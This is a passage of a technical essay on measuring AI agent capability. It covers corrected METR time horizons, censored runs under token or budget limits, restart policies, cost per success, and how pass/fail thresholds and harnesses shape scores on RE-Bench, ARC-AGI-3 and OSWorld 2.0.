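With METR's usual curve, the corrected 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 7.6 hours instead of 12. That implies a $b$ of about 0.45, so doubling the variance of the errors would lengthen the horizon by about 57% on average. Errors blur the difference between short and long tasks, which flattens the success curve and affects the horizons in much the same way as METR's regularization mistake.

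| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50%, original | 50%, corrected | 80%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as METR uses | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes |
| Logistic with a 99.5% cap | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 85 minutes |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 90 minutes |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 74 minutes |

The four curves agree much better after the correction. The curve with a shared slope barely moves at 50%, probably because one strong model's results can't flatten it much.

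The correction is very uncertain. Doubling the variance increased the Opus 4.6 horizon by between 0% and 150%, and applying that range in reverse puts the corrected horizon between 4.8 and 12 hours. Barry's overall guess is that correcting errors in task lengths would lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but he can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so applying it would slow the most recent part of the trend. At METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024, a fall from 12 hours to 7.6 equals about two months of progress.

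SIMEX does not correct for selection on success, and Barry lists failed baselines among the things he could not model. Selection is probably the larger error for tasks with measured times of several hours, and overestimation is probably larger for tasks above eight hours, where nearly all lengths are estimates. Even above eight hours, it is uncertain which error is larger, because METR based some estimates on similar tasks that people had completed, and those times may already be too short.

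### Disputes over who the people were

Witkin's main objection is to the sample. HCAST's 140 participants, recruited mostly through the professional networks of METR's employees, made 563 attempts across the full set of tasks. METR's original suite has about three successful baselines per task, and Witkin argues that results from three acquaintances don't generalize to all software engineers.

Having few completion times per task is a smaller problem than a shared bias, because random errors in individual task lengths partly average out over the suite. If METR's contractors were all twice as fast as typical engineers, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving the horizons would delay their projection for month-long tasks by 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8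 years. This reasoning applies to a constant bias in recruitment but not to selection on success, which gets worse as tasks get longer and so can change the doubling time.

The task contributor distrusts the estimates more than the baselines. Nobody completed that contributor's HCAST task in a timed run, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. The tester and the contributor were both paid more if the reported time was longer. METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. When the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, the trend hardly changed, possibly because models at the time almost never solved those tasks. This result is less reassuring now, because the strongest models have time horizons as long as many of the estimated tasks.

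One of the METR paper's authors replied in the comments that METR had already spent over \$150,000 on baselines and wished it had them for every task, but probably never would. Another said that METR was more confident in an exponential trend than in the exact doubling time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the contractors as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It also says their times are probably longer than an expert's would be in everyday work, because the contractors start without knowing the project.

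Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity with the code on real software issues from METR's own codebase. In four comparisons, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One issue, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93, and models failed it in about 30 attempts. Across the issues, models performed roughly as well as the contractors' times would predict and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours, but could take somebody who knows the code a few minutes.

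## Runs stopped by a time, token or money limit

METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per attempt. Evaluators also limit AI models, usually by tokens, money or hours, and two tests from 2026 show how much results can depend on the limit.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 completions in 10 runs for a newer version of the same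 model and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few runs, a gap of three completions could be due to chance.

The other test is a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean within \$300 and 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt at each conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none. All the failed attempts ran out of budget, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

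Astra then made further attempts with larger budgets and changes to the agent's setup. Across all its attempts, which cost over \$220,000, it solved five conjectures.

| Conjecture | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | \$405 and \$1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | \$47 to \$271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | \$154 to \$249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | \$363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | \$617 |

Every solution to the three extra conjectures cost more than \$300, so the larger budgets probably mattered more than the repetition. Repetition helped too, since Astra solved 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts.

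### What a failure within the limit means

Astra's 66 failures can be counted as they are when measuring how many of these conjectures it can solve for \$300 each. But when estimating how much money it needs, each failure is a right-censored observation, which shows only that the attempt would have needed more than \$300.

Let $T$ be the budget a run needs to succeed, and $F(B)$ the probability that $T \le B$. A score under the limit $B$ estimates $F(B)$, so scores under different limits estimate different quantities.

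A single set of runs is enough to calculate the score at any limit up to the one used. In the benchmark run, Astra would have scored 0% with a limit of \$200 and 2.9% with a limit of \$250. Because of a metering error, the score at a higher limit is also known. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated costs from the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. Attempts that reached the \$300 limit had actually cost \$545 to \$572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed one success from the score, the \$405 disproof of conjecture 1. With a true limit of \$540, Astra would have scored 4.4%.

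Scoring a long run at a lower limit assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under that limit. Astra had a tool that reported its remaining budget, but the tool still showed about \$140 left when Astra had spent \$300. Astra might have paced its work differently if the tool had shown the correct figure.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate on hacking tasks by about the same number of points. About 8% of the tasks could be solved with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 5.4 points per doubling, so gaining another 25 points would take a limit of 1.25 billion tokens if the pattern held.

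Newer models gained more from large limits than older ones did, so a low limit makes the progress between them look smaller. AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens for the shorter hacking tasks from which it calculates time horizons. It accepts that this understates what models can do, but keeps the limit fixed so that results stay comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and without the limit it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

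The number of runs behind a curve of results against budget can also change as the budget grows. On The Last Ones, AISI averaged results from 15 runs of some older models up to 10 million tokens, but from only five runs between 10 million and 100 million, so the later part of those curves is noisier. It would also be biased if an evaluator gave the larger budget only to runs that were going well.

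### Ten runs and the Kaplan–Meier estimate

Suppose an evaluator runs a task ten times with a budget of 100 units per run. Three runs succeed, after 20, 40 and 70 units. A server fault ends two others at 50 units, and the remaining five reach the limit.

The five runs that reached the limit did not succeed within 100 units, but the two lost runs might have succeeded with the 50 units they had left. Counting the lost runs as failures gives a success rate of 30%, which is too low on average. Dropping them gives three out of eight, or 37.5%, which is too high on average because a run can be lost at 50 units only if it hasn't already succeeded. Dropping lost runs therefore removes slow or unsuccessful runs but keeps all the early successes.

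The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each lost run for as long as it lasted. Whenever a run succeeds, the evaluator calculates the share of the runs still going that did not succeed at that point, and multiplies these shares together:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of successes at budget $t_i$, $n_i$ is the number of runs still going just before it, and $S(t)$ is the estimated probability that a run has not succeeded by $t$.

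| Budget used | Runs still going | Successes | Estimated share without a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| 40 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 |
| 70 | 6 | 1 | 0.8 × 5/6 = 0.667 |

The estimated success rate by 100 units is therefore 33%. Six runs continued past 50 units and one of them succeeded, so the method in effect counts each lost run as one sixth of a success.

The 33% figure is fair only if the lost runs were as likely to succeed as the six that continued. If the server failed because an agent was using too much memory on an approach that would have failed anyway, 33% is too high.

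An evaluator can ensure that the assumption holds by choosing at random which runs to continue. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, use this idea to predict an upper bound on the number of interactions an agent will need for a task. They point out that the bounds become too high if a method treats every stopped run as having exceeded its bound, and too low if it ignores the errors that stopping hides. Each run's chance of continuing is known, so their method can weight the runs that do continue by one over that chance.

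For example, suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed within 100 units, and the evaluator can continue only 15 of the other 60 runs up to 1,000 units. If the evaluator picks the 15 at random and 3 of them succeed, each of those successes counts as four, so the estimated success rate by 1,000 units is 52%. Without the extra runs, the data would contain no information about success rates at budgets above 100 units, however they were analyzed.

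### Runs in which the agent gives up

If the agent itself had ended the two runs that stopped at 50 units, for instance by submitting a wrong answer, they could no longer succeed, and the correct estimate would be 30%.

When a run ends because the agent gives up, statisticians call that a competing event, and treating it as censoring can cause a large error. Suppose the agent gives up after 10 units in 40 of 100 runs, succeeds later in 30 and reaches the limit in 30. The success rate within the limit is 30%, but a Kaplan–Meier estimate that treats the 40 as censored gives 50%. That is the success rate among the other 60 runs, and it would apply to the 40 only if they could have continued and were equally likely to succeed.

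*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) distinguishes between robot moves that ran out of time and moves that failed. Four AI models each controlled a robot arm that moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, with a time limit of 30 seconds per item. If time ran out, the paper treated the unfinished move as right-censored. If the robot lost an item outside the workspace, left a dropped item lying or needed a safety stop, the paper gave the move an infinite completion time. These hard failures stay in the Kaplan–Meier calculation, so the success curve levels off below 100%.

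The coding still depends on a judgement that a robot that runs out of time might have succeeded later. The analysis treats a robot that would repeat the same failed grasp forever in the same way, because it also runs out of time.

Arkhangelskiy summarises each curve with a restricted mean, which is the average time until success when any time above a cap counts as the cap. It equals the area under $S(t)$ up to the cap. In the ten-run example, the area is $20 + 18 + 24 + 20 = 82$ units. The table compares the restricted mean with two other summaries for three of the models. (The fourth, SmolVLA, was clearly the worst.)

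| Summary | GR00T | OpenPI | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within 30 seconds | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Restricted mean, capped at 240 seconds | 77.2 s | 77.7 s | 100.9 s |
| Chance of beating a human operator's time | 9.5% | 10.0% | 13.4% |

ACT comes last on the first two measures but first on the third, because it has more very quick successes. Its curve crosses those of the other two models, so the best model depends on how much time the user allows. There were too few runs to tell whether GR00T or OpenPI was better.

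### Tasks that no budget will solve

On real tasks, unlike in the first section's exponential example, some runs may never succeed at any budget. A conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms and so have neither a proof nor a disproof. Other tasks have faulty graders, or need an idea that a particular model will never produce. If even a small share of runs can never succeed, the average budget needed for success is infinite, so an evaluator should report $F(B)$ or a restricted mean instead.

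A long flat stretch in a success curve suggests that the remaining runs have little chance of success, but can't prove it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, including solutions by people and by AI systems outside its own tests. Astra had failed to solve 12 of the 17 in every attempt that Adamczewski and Bloom reported. Those 12 were solvable, although this doesn't show that Astra would have solved them with more money.

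### One long run or several short ones

A fixed total budget can pay for one long run or several shorter ones. Suppose an evaluator stops each unsuccessful run at a cutoff $c$ and starts again from a clean state. A total budget $B$ then pays for $q$ runs of length $c$ and one last run of length $r$, with $B = qc + r$. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-\big(1-F(c)\big)^q\big(1-F(r)\big),$$

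compared with $F(B)$ for a single run. When $r$ is zero, this is simply pass@q for runs of length $c$. As with pass@k, the evaluator must apply the formula to each task before averaging.

If the time to success is exponentially distributed, restarting a run is as good as continuing it, because an unfinished run is no closer to success than a new one. Restarting helps when agents tend to succeed early or get stuck, and it hurts when success usually comes late.

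Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, used recorded runs to calculate the effect of restarting on 19 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, all from the mathematics library SymPy. Each run could make up to 30 calls to the model, and tests were run after each action to find when the code first passed. GPT-5.6 Luna was run five times on each issue, and DeepSeek V4 Flash five times on each of the first seven. The table compares a single 30-call run with restarting after 16 calls, which leaves 14 for the second run.

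| Model and issues | One run of 30 calls | Restart after 16 calls | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, first 7 issues | 82.86% | 85.14% | +2.29 |
| DeepSeek, same 7 issues | 68.57% | 26.29% | −42.29 |
| Luna, 7 new issues | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Luna, 5 harder issues | 4% | 0% | −4 |
| Luna, all 19 issues | 68.42% | 68.21% | −0.21 |

DeepSeek lost so much because it often needed more than 16 calls. On one issue, its four successful runs took 21 to 27 calls, so the restart policy reduced its estimated success rate from 80% to zero.

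Luna's gain came entirely from that issue. Four of its five runs succeeded within nine calls, and the fifth never succeeded. Restarting the fifth run would give it an 80% chance of success, which raises the estimated success rate on the issue from 80% to 96%. Because the issue is one of seven, those 16 points add 2.29 points to Luna's overall score. When Jain and Vedam chose the cutoff for each issue using only the other six, Luna's score fell to 75.54%, more than seven points below its single-run score.

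Using observed success rates in the formula also introduces the plug-in bias that affects pass@k. If a run has a true 80% chance of succeeding whether it is limited to 14 or 16 calls, a restart policy succeeds 96% of the time, but estimates from five recorded runs average 92.8%. The bias makes restarts look less successful than they are, but is far too small to explain DeepSeek's loss.

Jain and Vedam also gave Luna 20 new runs, of up to 60 calls each, on four issues that it had failed in all five earlier runs. One run succeeded, at call 17, and none succeeded after call 30. This is weak evidence against long runs, because 17 of the 20 ended early after three invalid responses in a row and only two used all 60 calls.

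Those early endings are competing events, and they leave calls unused. With a budget of 60 calls, the estimated success rate was 5% for one run and 9% for two runs of 30 calls each. A third policy, which restarted only when a run ended early, also reached 9%. The gain therefore came from using the leftover calls, and stopping unfinished runs at 30 calls added nothing.

### Expected cost per success

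A success rate says little about how much a success costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. For runs with a limit $B$, it estimates

$$\frac{\text{average cost per run}}{\text{success rate}} = \frac{E[\min(T,B)]}{F(B)},$$

where the numerator is the restricted mean with a cap of $B$, provided that unsuccessful runs use their whole budget. Dividing total running time by completions gave the average completion time only for exponential times. As an estimate of cost per success under a given limit, the same division works for any distribution.

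On one of Irregular's hacking tasks, a model succeeded in 1.7% of its runs at an average cost of \$3.81 per run, or an average of \$224 per success. Either that \$224 average or half of it would be a misleading budget for an attacker. About 36% of attackers who spent \$224 on repeated runs would still have no success, and a 95% chance of at least one success would cost about \$670.

The limit affects cost per success in two opposite ways. A very low limit stops runs before they can succeed, while a very high one wastes money on runs that are stuck. In the ten-run example, the Kaplan–Meier estimates give these values:

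| Limit | Average cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| 40 | 38 | 20% | 190 |
| 70 | 62 | 33% | 186 |
| 100 | 82 | 33% | 246 |

AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on difficult hacking tasks, and they recommend looking for the limit with the lowest cost. An evaluator should check that limit on new runs, since the best limit in a small sample, like Luna's 16-call cutoff, may rank first only because of one lucky success.

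Cost estimates based on rare successes are also very uncertain. On another of Irregular's tasks, the success rate was 4.16%, and the average cost was \$40.18 per run and \$965 per success. If that rate came from one success in 24 runs, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be from \$190 to \$38,000.

If no run succeeds, the estimated cost per success is infinite. Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before stopping, since failure after \$10,000 means much more than failure after \$2. If $n$ runs at one task all fail, the $3/n$ bound implies that the cost per success is probably at least a third of the total spent, so spending \$10,000 without a success suggests a cost of at least \$3,300 per success under that protocol.

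An average cost over different tasks may be far from the cost of any single task. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of solving an Erdős conjecture at roughly \$10,000, based on \$300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. But Astra solved conjecture 74 in all six attempts at an average of \$159, and made 172 attempts on 56 of the conjectures it never solved. Someone with \$10,000 could expect about one solution by trying many conjectures once each, but might get none by spending it all on a conjecture that Astra never solved.

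Expected cost per success is the better measure when failures do little harm, attempts can be repeated and a success is easy to recognise, as with a proof that Lean can check. It also allows a fair comparison between a cheap model that rarely succeeds and an expensive one that often does. Prices change and users pay different amounts, so evaluators should report token counts as well as dollars. The chance of success within the available time and attempts matters more than average cost when a single failure would alert an attacker's target, or when a customer needs an answer by the end of the day.

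## Partial progress scored as pass or fail: RE-Bench, ARC-AGI-3 and OSWorld 2.0

Cost per success, like pass@k and METR's horizons, counts every run as either a success or a failure. But many tasks produce a graded result, such as the speed of a program or the number of correct entries on a form, and the evaluator has to decide where on that scale success begins. (METR's 50% and 80% are a different kind of threshold, since they apply to the success rate and not to the score of a run.)

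### The RE-Bench pass mark

METR's pass mark for RE-Bench is the average human score after about eight hours of work. For graded tasks in HCAST, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the score the human contractors were trying to reach.

Suppose a model's scores on a task follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the pass mark is 1.0. If the mean score is $\mu$, the success rate is the normal probability $\Phi((\mu-1)/0.2)$. Raising the mean from 0.9 to 1.1 lifts the success rate from 31% to 69%. The same gain of 0.2 far from the pass mark can leave the success rate almost unchanged.

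| Mean score | Success rate | Pass/fail runs needed to match one graded run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 20 |
| 0.7 | 6.7% | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 31% | 1.7 |
| 1.1 | 69% | 1.7 |
| 1.3 | 93% | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 99.4% | 20 |

The last column shows how much information is lost by applying the threshold. An evaluator who knows the standard deviation can estimate the mean score from the success rate, but the variance of that estimate is $p(1-p)/\phi(z)^2$ times that of a simple average of the scores. Here $p$ is the success rate, $z$ is the distance from the mean to the pass mark in standard deviations, and $\phi$ is the normal density. The factor is smallest when half of the runs pass, and even then an evaluator needs 57% more runs with pass/fail scoring to get the same precision.

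The success rate also depends on how much the scores vary. A model with a mean score of 0.9 passes 40% of the time if its standard deviation is 0.4, but only 2% if it is 0.05. More variable scores raise the success rate when the mean is below the pass mark and lower it when the mean is above.

METR's choice of pass mark has some justification. If human scores are roughly symmetric, about half of the people reach the group's average. A model with the same distribution of scores would also pass about half the time, which is consistent with a 50% horizon of eight hours. Kwa and colleagues also tried continuous scoring, and OpenAI's o3 still lay above their long-run trend. This gives the trend some support, although RE-Bench supplied only seven of the 170 tasks and many of the others had no graded score.

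### Smooth gains that look abrupt

The same effect is central to a dispute about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tests, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

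Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that the jumps may come from the choice of metric. Scores jump on all-or-nothing measures such as exact match, while the probability the model gives to each correct token rises smoothly with scale.

A test might count a ten-token answer as correct only if all ten tokens are right. If errors are independent and the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 11% and 35%. A model with 50% per-token accuracy would probably score zero on 200 such questions. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would think that the ability arrived near the end of this progression.

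The main reply is that some jumps persist under continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports such cases, while accepting that these metrics smooth other jumps. For example, models trained from different random starting points can fall into two separate groups, one with the ability and one without it. The average score may then rise gradually with model size even when no single model acquires the ability gradually. Because averaging graded scores can hide a real jump and applying a threshold can create a false one, an evaluator needs to see how the scores are distributed.

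Schaeffer's argument also helps less with forecasting than it may seem to. Suppose a smooth trend predicts that the next model will get 90% of tokens right, give or take two points. The predicted exact-match score on a ten-token answer is then anywhere from 28% to 43%. And a model that usually gets nine of the ten tokens right has little value to someone who needs the whole answer.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

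ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover both the rules and the goal without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, defines intelligence as efficiency, so the score depends on how many actions the player takes, not counting reasoning steps.

If a person needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI earns

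$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, up to a cap. Twice as many actions as the person earn 25%, and ten times as many earn 1%. A level that the AI doesn't complete earns nothing. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on, and the total is the average over games. In a game with six levels, level 1 is worth 1/21 of the score and level 6 is worth 6/21. An AI that completes only the first five can get at most 71%, however efficient it is.

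To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent on any level once it has taken five times as many actions as a person. The agent could have earned at most 4% on that level. But agents play the levels in order, so a stopped agent also scores nothing on later levels. Suppose that in a six-level game, an agent would need six times as many actions as a person on level 2 and would match human efficiency on the other five levels. Its score for the game would be 91% without the cut-off and 5% with it.

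### How the launch scores rose

In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest ARC-AGI-3 score of any frontier model, at 0.37%. The April revision of the ARC-AGI-3 paper gives the highest score as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 0.25% in the first version. In a set of 55 six-level games, a model would score 0.50% if it completed the first level of about six games at human efficiency and nothing else.

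Between the two versions, on 14 April, ARC Prize changed two rules. Originally, $h$ was the action count of the second-best of about ten people, but now it is the median person's action count on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach. ARC Prize also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level no longer keeps an otherwise excellent player below 100%.

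If an agent takes more actions than either baseline, its score grows with the square of $h$. For example, changing the baseline from a second-best person's 10 actions to a median person's 14 would nearly double the score. The new cap can add at most 15% to a level's score, so it can't explain the doubling of Opus 4.6's score by itself. The *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 games on the same day, but all 15 are in the public set, and the official scores come from a private set.

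The median in this rule includes only people who completed the level, so the baseline excludes failures, as METR's human times do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people completed each one, and only 2 of 14 completed the public game bp35.

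In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 objects that the metric penalizes anything below human level and can't measure anything above it, which makes it close to pass or fail in practice. The formula does give partial credit below human level, since an agent that takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%. The objection is right about the top of the scale. An agent reaches the 115% cap by using 7% fewer actions than the median person, and an agent that uses half as many also gets 115%, although it would score 400% without the cap.

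### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra came close to that maximum in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. Both scores are on the semi-private games, a hidden set that ARC Prize uses for models behind an API.

The harnesses differ in what they keep from one action to the next. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes that Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long histories to fit in the model's context.

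| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The scoring rule probably widens the gap, because an agent that forgets rules it learned earlier does worse on the later levels, which build on those rules and carry the most weight. Forgetting may also explain the odd result in the first row, since a model that does no private reasoning has no reasoning to forget.

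OpenAI had argued against the official harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning kept and long histories summarised, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models with these settings, so a test without them doesn't show what customers get. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark.

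ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things and now publishes both scores. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with it. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

The foundation's paper argued against special harnesses because they don't generalise. One built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The paper's objection applies to harnesses designed with these games in mind. OpenAI's two settings are general features of its products, so OpenAI has the better case on this point. ARC Prize's case for a common interface still holds for comparisons, but the same rules can lower one model's score more than another's. A model trained to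 rely on its private reasoning loses more in the Standard harness than one that writes its plans in its replies.

Neither position supports comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the two figures come from different harnesses, but that the comparison still circulated widely, including in TNW's own coverage. OpenAI's launch table also puts them side by side, with a footnote on Astra's settings. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. The nearest figure for Sol with OpenAI's settings is the 38.3% on the easier public games.

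### Full completion and partial credit in OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper by XLANG Lab and collaborators, explains that pass/fail scoring would give the same score to an agent that made no meaningful progress and one that did most of the work but missed a final check. The benchmark therefore has an average of 27 checkpoints per task. It checks them against the final state of the computer, in any order, which avoids the fixed sequence that made the milestone method underestimate success.

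Each run gets two scores. Partial credit is the weighted share of checkpoints the agent satisfied. Full completion requires satisfying every checkpoint, just as exact match requires every part of a long answer to be correct. In the paper's best result, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% partial credit.

OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but this is a partial-credit score from a later release of the benchmark, on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. These differences make it misleading to read the rise from Opus 4.8's 20.6% as a more than threefold improvement in about two months. The table adds results from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a copy of the public leaderboard.

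| Model | Tasks | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | All 108 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | All 108 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | All 108 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Leaderboard | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline subset | not given | 65.7% |
| Opus 5 | Offline subset | not given | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline subset | not given | 72.6% |

Sol's partial credit differs by only three points between the leaderboard and the offline subset, but its partial-credit and full-completion scores on the leaderboard are 35 points apart. Most of the gap between 20.6% and 72.6% therefore probably comes from the metric. Leaderboard entries with partial credit between 68% and 73% fully complete 31% to 39% of tasks. If the same relationship holds for the offline tasks, Astra would fully complete roughly a third of them.

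Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% for full completion on OSWorld 2.0, but Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* notes that Anthropic's run used modified tasks and grading.

The metric can also change how models rank. Opus 4.7 is five points ahead of GPT-5.5 on full completion and about half a point behind on partial credit. On the tasks each model didn't complete, GPT-5.5 earned an average of 42% of the credit and Opus 4.7 earned 38%. With 108 tasks, chance could explain both differences, but the same kind of reversal can happen between pass@k and pass^k.

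The two scores on OSWorld 2.0 also indicate that some tasks go well from start to finish while others go badly early on. If an agent had the same independent chance of satisfying each of 27 checkpoints, the observed 54.8% partial credit would imply almost no completed tasks, and the observed 20.6% completion rate would require partial credit of 94%.

### Modelling the graded score

When partial progress is informative, an evaluator can fit a statistical model to the scores and keep the information that a pass/fail threshold discards. The right method depends on how the scores are distributed.

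**Ordered categories** suit results such as no credit, some credit and full completion. A common model gives each AI model an ability $\theta$ and each boundary between categories a cutpoint $c_k$, with

$$P(\text{category } k \text{ or higher}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-c_k)}}.$$

A higher $\theta$ multiplies the odds of crossing every boundary by the same factor. This roughly holds for GPT-5.5 and the weaker MiniMax M3 on OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 got no credit on 19% of tasks and completed 13%, while MiniMax M3 got no credit on 45% and completed 4.6%. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore 3.5 times as high for earning any credit and 3.1 times as high for full completion. Opus 4.7 fits this pattern less well. In the run that XLANG Lab used for this analysis, it completed about as many tasks as GPT-5.5 but got no credit on 31% of all tasks. If that difference is real, one ability score can't describe both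 models.

**Fractional regression** suits scores that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. METR's formula for fitting time horizons also works with an average partial score in place of the success rate $S$, although the usual standard errors no longer apply. The 50% point then becomes the task length at which the model earns half of the credit on average. GPT-5.5 earns about half of the credit on OSWorld 2.0, so its 50% point would probably be near the median task length of 1.6 hours. But it fully completes fewer than a quarter of the tasks shorter than 45 minutes, so reading that 50% point as an ordinary time horizon would badly overestimate what GPT-5.5 can finish.

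**Censoring** suits scores with a cap. On ARC-AGI-3, modeling the action counts directly is simplest and keeps the information above the cap. In one Provider Adapter run, for example, Astra used 52% fewer actions per level than the median person, a difference not visible in its score of 98.6%. A level that an agent fails to finish within five times the human actions is a right-censored observation if the agent might have finished it later, but often it would not have. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve games but waste many actions. Reporting the share of levels completed and the efficiency on those levels separately would describe these results better than a single number.

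### When only the threshold counts

Partial credit is the wrong measure for some uses, even when an evaluator models it carefully. An employee can't submit 90% of an expense claim, and an exploit that almost works gives an attacker no access. Evaluators also use judgement to set the checkpoint weights, and an agent may earn most of the credit on the easy parts of a task. XLANG Lab uses full completion as its primary metric, and Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts that score and keeps partial credit in its data file.

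The pass mark should depend on how the result will be used, rather than being fixed by the test. RE-Bench's average human score is a reasonable pass mark for testing whether a model can match a typical expert. A company that wants to know whether a model can improve its best existing program needs a higher mark, which it could apply itself if evaluators published the raw scores.

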